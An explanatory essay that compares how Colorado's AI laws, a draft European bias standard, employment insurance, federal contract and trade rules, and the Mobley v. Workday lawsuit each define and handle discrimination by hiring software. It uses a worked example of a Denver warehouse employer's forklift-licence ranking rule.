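Colorado's 2024 AI law, an early target of the federal campaign against state rules, covered software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Legislators, standards committees, insurers, purchasing officials and trade negotiators all write rules that affect such software. Discrimination is the same harm in each forum, and a hypothetical case makes their responses easier to compare.

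A logistics company in Denver advertises warehouse jobs and gets 500 applications from white people and 300 from Black people. Its software ranks all 800, and the company interviews the top 284.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 300 |
| Interviewed | 200 | 84 |
| Selection rate | 40 percent | 28 percent |

The lower rate divided by the higher one is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. US officials have judged this ratio by the four-fifths rule since 1978, when federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the company would have had to interview 96 Black applicants, 12 more than it did.

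The rule is crude because it ignores the number of applicants. If the software had treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand. But if the company had interviewed 20 of 50 white applicants and 8 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.67, and chance alone would produce such a gap more than one time in five. The guidelines therefore let agencies discount gaps that rest on small numbers.

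A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination either. The Denver software receives no information about race. It ranks people who already have a forklift licence above everyone else, and 250 of the white applicants have one, compared with 105 of the Black applicants. In court, the company would have to show that the licence is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants could still win by showing that the company had refused a workable alternative with a smaller gap, such as training new staff to drive forklifts. Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact, and it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

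### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's legislature passed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered high-risk AI systems, those that make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. The Act required developers and the organisations that used their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The term included unlawful differences in outcome as well as treatment, so it could apply to the forklift rule.

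An employer like the Denver company would have had to:

- run a risk management programme for its AI systems;
- complete an impact assessment of each system every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change, covering its purpose, its data, how well it performed and the risk of discrimination;
- tell applicants that it used AI, give rejected ones the reasons, and offer them a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, to have a person review the decision;
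- tell the state attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that a system had discriminated.

The act set no maximum gap between groups. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly audits that calculate selection ratios, but Colorado left each employer to decide how to measure discrimination and whether it had been careful enough. Only the attorney general could sue, and an employer that had followed the act's steps would have started with a legal presumption in its favour. The Denver company would still have had to look for the gap and record what it found.

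State Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the act. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). One was that the act regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Businesses complained that it was too broad, costly and vague. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser were among those who had asked for more time, and that August legislators moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

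In 2026 the federal government added pressure through President Trump's executive order and by joining xAI's lawsuit. Weiser said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. Rodriguez was again a sponsor, and the bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

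Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that legislators removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They kept requirements for transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

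The new rights help an applicant whose record contains a mistake. They do much less about the forklift rule, because each notice covers one decision about one person. None of the 216 rejected Black applicants could work out the 0.70 ratio from a notice, since that takes everybody's results. A human reviewer might correctly confirm each rejection, because the applicant doesn't have a licence. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but somebody has to find the gap before anyone can use that law to challenge it.

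### Bias that the developer does not want

In Europe, the details of the same problem went to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the AI Act. Its draft on bias, prEN 18283, comes from a working group on engineering. The German standards body DIN lists the draft as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and dates the English version to November 2026. The abstract describes measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in the data that developers use to build or test a system, and in the model, where design choices can cause bias even if the data is sound.

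The abstract's definition of bias includes whatever is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by their own specification of the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Part of the definition therefore depends on what the two companies wanted the system to do. The abstract sets no limit on the gap between groups and prescribes no single way of measuring it.

The choice of measure can decide the result. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report that the European bodies adopted in 2023, lists several measures. If the Denver company defines a suitable applicant as one with a forklift licence, the software scores as follows.

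| Measure | What it compares | White | Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 28% | Unequal |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of suitable applicants selected | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 0% | 0% | Equal |
| Equalized odds | Both shares, of suitable and of unsuitable applicants | 80% and 0% | 80% and 0% | Equal |

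The software looks fair on three of the four measures. A larger share of the white applicants have a licence, so no adjustment would satisfy all four measures unless the software stopped preferring applicants who have one. A developer therefore has to choose which measures to satisfy, and each choice can be reasonable. But the last three measures share the weakness of accepting the company's definition of a suitable applicant, which in this case causes the gap.

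The word "unwanted" probably comes from international standards work, since it was already in the title of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). JTC 21 has approved that document as a technical specification, which, as *Standardised bias* stresses, is not a standard. JTC 21's earlier dispute over ISO's definition of risk was about the same habit of starting from the organisation's aims instead of the people affected. That habit seems to have survived in the draft on bias, where it is harder to notice.

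The AI Act limits how far a company can take this. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system, which includes hiring software, to check its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. A provider can't make an illegal gap legal by calling it wanted. But it may not know which gaps are illegal, because courts decide that case by case. Even the public bodies that help victims of discrimination have trouble with this. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for these bodies, covers the lack of data for measuring bias and the task of matching fairness measures to the law.

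The committee's separate draft on risk management would have to deal with any discrimination that remains after testing. JTC 21 finished that draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The duties that both drafts support won't apply to hiring software until December 2027.

### What an employer's insurance pays for

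Employment practices liability insurance pays an employer's legal fees, settlements and damages when staff or job applicants sue over discrimination, harassment or unfair dismissal. Coverage usually depends on the wrong alleged, not the tool that caused it, so a lawsuit over the 0.70 ratio would normally be covered whether a manager or a program had ranked the applicants. If the Denver company spent $150,000 on lawyers and then settled for $400,000, a policy with a $50,000 deductible would pay the other $500,000, provided its limit was high enough.

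Verisk's generative AI exclusions make little difference here because they alter general liability policies, which usually leave out employment claims. Berkley's broader exclusion is more relevant because it applies to directors' cover, which insurers often sell in one package with employment cover. If insurers copied wording that broad into the employment part, the Denver company could lose its protection, since a program that ranks people fits almost any definition of AI.

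Many American states don't allow a company to insure itself against its own deliberate wrongdoing. New York's insurance regulator decided in 1994 that insurers could cover disparate impact claims but not an employer's intentional discrimination. Disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that software is most likely to cause by accident, is therefore the easiest kind to insure.

Insurers could ask on an application form which AI tools an employer uses and whether anyone has tested them for bias. There is little public evidence that they make such a test a condition of cover, partly because insurers seldom publish their questionnaires. They also have less reason to insist on testing because most rejected applicants never learn how the software ranked them, so most disparities never lead to a claim. A test could raise the insurer's costs by producing a document that applicants use in court.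 Shauhin Talesh found that employment insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits, which suggests they would be at least as interested in how an employer documents its hiring as in whom it hires.

If the Denver software had a language model as a material feature and a federal agency bought it, GSA's contract clause would require reasonable efforts to make the output accurate and objective, and would let the government test it for ideological content. The clause would not limit the gap between racial groups. If the software came from Canada or Mexico, USMCA's source code clause would let an American regulator demand the code to investigate one complaint, but not require disclosure as a condition of selling any such program.

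### Mobley v. Workday

Courts apply rules that other people wrote, so they aren't quite a sixth forum. They are a useful check because anyone with a legal claim can sue, whatever a committee or insurer has decided to measure.

In the leading case, which began in 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. He argued that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

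The first dispute was over whether Mobley could sue the software company, Workday, since it wasn't the one hiring. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If that holds, applicants can bring a single case against a program used by thousands of employers, instead of suing each employer separately with a fraction of the evidence.

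Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that in May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other older applicants so that they could join the age claim. Workday told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection through its system in the period concerned. That is a count of applications, not people, and it includes rejections that had nothing to do with AI, but it gives an idea of how many decisions one company's software can affect.

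Most of the argument in 2026 has been over which laws apply. Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination law does not protect applicants, as opposed to employees, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading, while a 2017 decision in Mobley's own district court had gone the other way. Judge Lin sided with the applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case, lists what followed:

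- On June 1 she ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it.
- On June 22 she refused to drop the claims under California law, since Workday has its headquarters there.
- On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal at once against her decision on the age law.

The case was still at this stage in August, when *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Bramwell, 2026) described it. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. In January the judge said that evidence indicated the lawyers for Mobley and the other applicants had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could represent such a large group.

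The privilege ruling weakens the idea that courts will make up for what other forums leave out. Workday has test results that might answer the main question, but the applicants can't see them. They can still gather their own statistics from hiring records, but that takes longer and costs more. The ruling also gives other companies a reason to test for bias through their lawyers, much as some cyber insurers have handled security failures. Without some such protection, though, companies might test less, which wouldn't help applicants either.

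### The retreat from disparate impact

The four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, opposed Workday's attempt to end Mobley's case. The agency cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. The EEOC has since stopped investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports.

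On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. This is a serious argument, because the Denver company might respond to a ratio of 0.70 by quietly moving 12 Black applicants up the list because of their race, which would itself be unlawful. But the company could also narrow the gap lawfully by dropping the licence requirement for everyone and training the people it hires. The disparate impact test is supposed to push employers towards that kind of change. Whether it does so more often than it encourages quotas is an empirical question that the constitutional argument can't settle.

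Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, National Law Review reports.

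Employers can still lose a disparate impact case because the opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The opinion concerns Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Mobley's age claim, which he can already invite others to join, rests on a different law. The four-fifths rule doesn't mention age.

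### Forum or politics

Each forum has its own idea of what a biased program is.

| Where | What counts as bias | Result for the Denver software |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Unlawful differences in treatment or outcome | The company must look for the gap every year and take reasonable care |
| Draft European standard | A measurable error in data or model, judged partly by the makers' and users' own specification | Depends on the measure they choose |
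| Employment insurance | A claim that somebody brings | Nothing happens until an applicant sues |
| GSA's contract clause | Mostly ideological slant in what a language model writes | The ratio is irrelevant |
| USMCA's source code clause | No definition | A regulator may see the code only in a specific case |

If politics alone explained these differences, forums under the same political control would agree, and a forum would change its position when its politics changed. Some of the evidence fits. Colorado's legislature replaced its own law within two years, under the same governor and with the same leading sponsor, so the change must have come from business opposition, federal pressure and second thoughts about cost. Illinois offers similar evidence with the opposite outcome, since its legislature banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, starting in January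 2026. Politics also explains the meaning of bias in federal contracts. Under President Biden, purchasing rules directed agencies to look for unequal outcomes. The present administration turned its attention to slant in the same period that it abandoned disparate impact.

Politics explains much less about how the insurers and the engineers treat bias. Under any president, an insurer that pays claims has to define bias as something a person can claim for. A standards committee needs tests that two laboratories can repeat, so it prefers quantities to judgments about fairness. ISO and IEC were already writing about "unwanted" bias before the change of government in Washington, and the European committee isn't under US control. The insurers' position depends on politics indirectly. If the Supreme Court struck down disparate impact liability, insurers would have almost nothing left to cover in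 a case like the Denver one, even though their forum would be the same.

The forum also affects how quickly politics can change enforcement. The president could stop the EEOC's investigations with only an order, but he could not stop Mobley's lawsuit, because a private person brought it under statutes that Congress had passed. The judge allowed most of the lawsuit to go ahead the same month that government lawyers called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional.

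On this evidence, politics better explains how much protection applicants get, but the forum better explains what its members can notice, as the forklift licence shows. A developer following the draft standard could report equal treatment of licence-holders without examining the licence requirement itself. An insurer would hear about the requirement only after a lawsuit, and neither GSA's clause nor the trade treaty would lead anyone to ask about it. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the company might have asked itself whether it needed the requirement, and in a disparate impact case, applicants could make it answer that question.
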